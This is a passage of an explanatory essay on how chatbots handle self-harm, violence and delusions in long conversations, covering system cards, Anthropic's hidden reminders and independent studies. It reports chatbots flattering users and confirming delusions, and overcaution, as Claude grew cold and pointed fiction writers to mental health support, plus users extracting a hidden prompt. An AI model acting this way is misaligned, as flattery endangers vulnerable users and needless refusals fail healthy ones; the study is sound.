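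OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports further progress. OpenAI tested Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals what the user intends, both with and without safety notes from other chats. Astra did significantly better than earlier models on all the tests. It was also less likely to refuse harmless requests, which matters because a chatbot could score well on safety by refusing everything.

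The blogger thezvi objects in *GPT 5.5* that OpenAI's mental health scores only show whether the model broke OpenAI's policy, when the important question is whether the reply helped or harmed the user. A chatbot that only gave a hotline number might never break a rule, but a lonely person might find it useless.

### Anthropic's reminders and tests

Anthropic has tried to make Claude more reliable in long chats by reminding it of its instructions. In 2025 it began adding a note, normally hidden from the user, to the end of the user's message in these chats. According to copies that users got Claude to reveal, the note instructed Claude to avoid flattery, point out flaws in ideas and watch for signs of mania, psychosis or a loss of contact with reality. According to Anthropic's published system prompt, it added such reminders because Claude may forget its instructions over long conversations.

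Putting instructions right before the reply is a sensible remedy if they lose influence as text accumulates. But many users complained that Claude turned cold or critical mid-project, and that it suggested mental health support to people writing fiction or working on unusual ideas. The length of the chat triggered the note, whether or not anything was wrong. We can't tell from forum complaints how often this happened, but a trigger based on length is bound to reach many healthy people, for the same reason a detector would.

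In December 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to about 99% of single messages that showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, but in only 86% of multi-turn conversations on the subject. When the model took over real conversations that older versions of Claude had begun, the figure was 70%. The older Opus 4.1 scored 56% and 36% on the two conversation tests. The three tests used different material, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of length alone. But the results do show that a single-message test can miss many failures, and that a company can train a model to do much better in the harder conditions.

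The 70% figure is relevant to another of OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI says that since 2025, ChatGPT has moved the sensitive parts of some conversations to a different model. That model then continues a transcript it didn't write. This happens in real use, although replay tests are often criticised for creating the same situation.

### What outside researchers found

Independent tests support the claim that newer models are better, but with large qualifications. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 in the ChatGPT app and through the developer interface, using 14 opening messages in each of the four conditions. In the app, research assistants pasted each message by hand. They graded every reply for bad behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and good ones, such as pushing back.

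In the app, GPT-4o showed about three times as much bad behaviour per turn as GPT-5. But GPT-5 still averaged nearly one instance of flattery per turn and flattered the user more often than it pushed back.

GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the developer interface as in the app, and it suggested outside help about a fortieth as often. GPT-5 differed less between the two settings and behaved somewhat worse in the app. A researcher who used only the developer interface would therefore have overestimated how much GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o for ordinary users. With 14 conversations in each condition, the exact ratios are uncertain, but a fortyfold difference is hard to attribute to chance.

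The researchers also compared their results for GPT-5, from early October 2025, with those another team obtained in August using the same openings and developer interface. Bad behaviours were about ten times as common as good ones in August, but good ones were far more common in October. The researchers present this as a warning that companies can change a model without changing its name. An update that OpenAI released on 3 October, and later credited with the big improvements in sensitive conversations, may explain the reversal. If the October tests used the updated model, they are independent evidence that the update worked.

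*Lost in Delusion* is larger and more recent. The researchers invented 30 users based on 40 reported cases of chatbots reinforcing delusions, then had a language model play these users in 4,200 conversations with six chatbots, each 16 turns long. In the last four turns, both the delusional users and their counterparts, who were distressed but not delusional, mentioned self-harm or harming others.

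When the user was delusional, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5% of their replies. Llama 3.3 70B did so in 41%, and the three smaller open models in 53–61%. How quickly the user's distress grew made almost no difference. Claude suggested outside help in 67% of conversations as soon as the user showed mild distress, and in nearly all by turn 8. It was also more dismissive of the user's feelings than GPT-5.5, so it may have given up some warmth to be firmer.

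Results from the open models give some support to interrupting long conversations. The longer a model had gone along with a delusional user's premises, the less likely it was to suggest help. The researchers call this "narrative debt". If they are right, clearing the context would make the chatbot more likely to suggest help again, though the user would still hold the belief. The finding is only a correlation, and it might arise because some delusions are easier to go along with, making the model both agree for longer and suggest help less often.

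The researchers then tried to fix the four open models with extra instructions. A standing safety prompt made them suggest help more often but did not clearly stop them from confirming delusions. Having the model assess the user's distress reduced harmful replies, except when the user was delusional. The best method had the model decide whether the user was delusional and then write itself advice about how to reply. But some of the models were so bad at deciding that better prompts can't replace better training for them. Llama 3.1 8B saw delusions in 62% of the messages from users who were merely distressed, and Olmo 3 7B missed 80% of the real ones.

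Child-safety reviewers rate the leading products less favorably. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) says that chatbots including ChatGPT and Claude had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm, but still rates them an unacceptable risk for teenagers who want emotional support. They could not safely handle the full range of mental health conditions, including lasting anxiety and depression. Bonifacic's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (2026) reports that the group gave the new ChatGPT for Teens the same rating in October 2026 after finding failures in five key areas.

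### What simulated users miss

Much of this evidence comes from conversations in which a language model plays the user. In one conversation in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, the simulated user finally agreed to call a crisis line, then kept chatting while reporting that it was in an ambulance and later that it had reached the hospital. GPT-5 responded encouragingly. A grader could count this as a success, but a real person might have closed the app at the first mention of a crisis line, or promised to call and not done it.

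Simulated users also don't lose sleep or grow fonder of a chatbot over months, and they stop when the test ends. The conversations in both studies lasted 20 turns or fewer, while Brooks's ran to over a million words. The app tests also used temporary chats, which excluded ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI's simulated users are deliberately adversarial, which makes them good at exposing failures but unlike someone who is grateful, polite and slowly losing touch with reality.

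*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) argues that most safety tests for mental health use small sets of simulated conversations, and that nobody knows how closely these resemble the way people really write. The researchers instead examined 20,000 real conversations. Four of the six work for Slingshot AI, which makes a mental health chatbot and so has an interest in which tests people trust, but their criticism still applies to the studies above. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* makes a similar point about its own simulated user.

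Automated judges can also miss gradual changes. In *Lost in Delusion*, the judge saw at most the three previous turns when it scored a reply, so a chatbot that became slightly more credulous every turn might look reasonable each time. The judge's safety scores agreed well with those of human annotators, but the annotators, like the judge, scored turns individually. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, the two human graders agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41 across the eight behaviours, and each agreed more with GPT-5's grades than with the other's. That could mean GPT-5 is a good judge, or that its grades are close to the average on questions where any two people will differ.

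OpenAI can avoid using artificial users by replaying real conversations. Before releasing GPT-5.5, it took recent chats, removed identifying details, had the new model rewrite the last reply and labelled the results automatically. The users' messages are typical, but the users never read the new replies, so this method can't show whether a better answer at turn 200 leads anyone to sleep, phone a friend or see a doctor. To learn that, researchers would have to follow people over time, with clinicians ready to step in.
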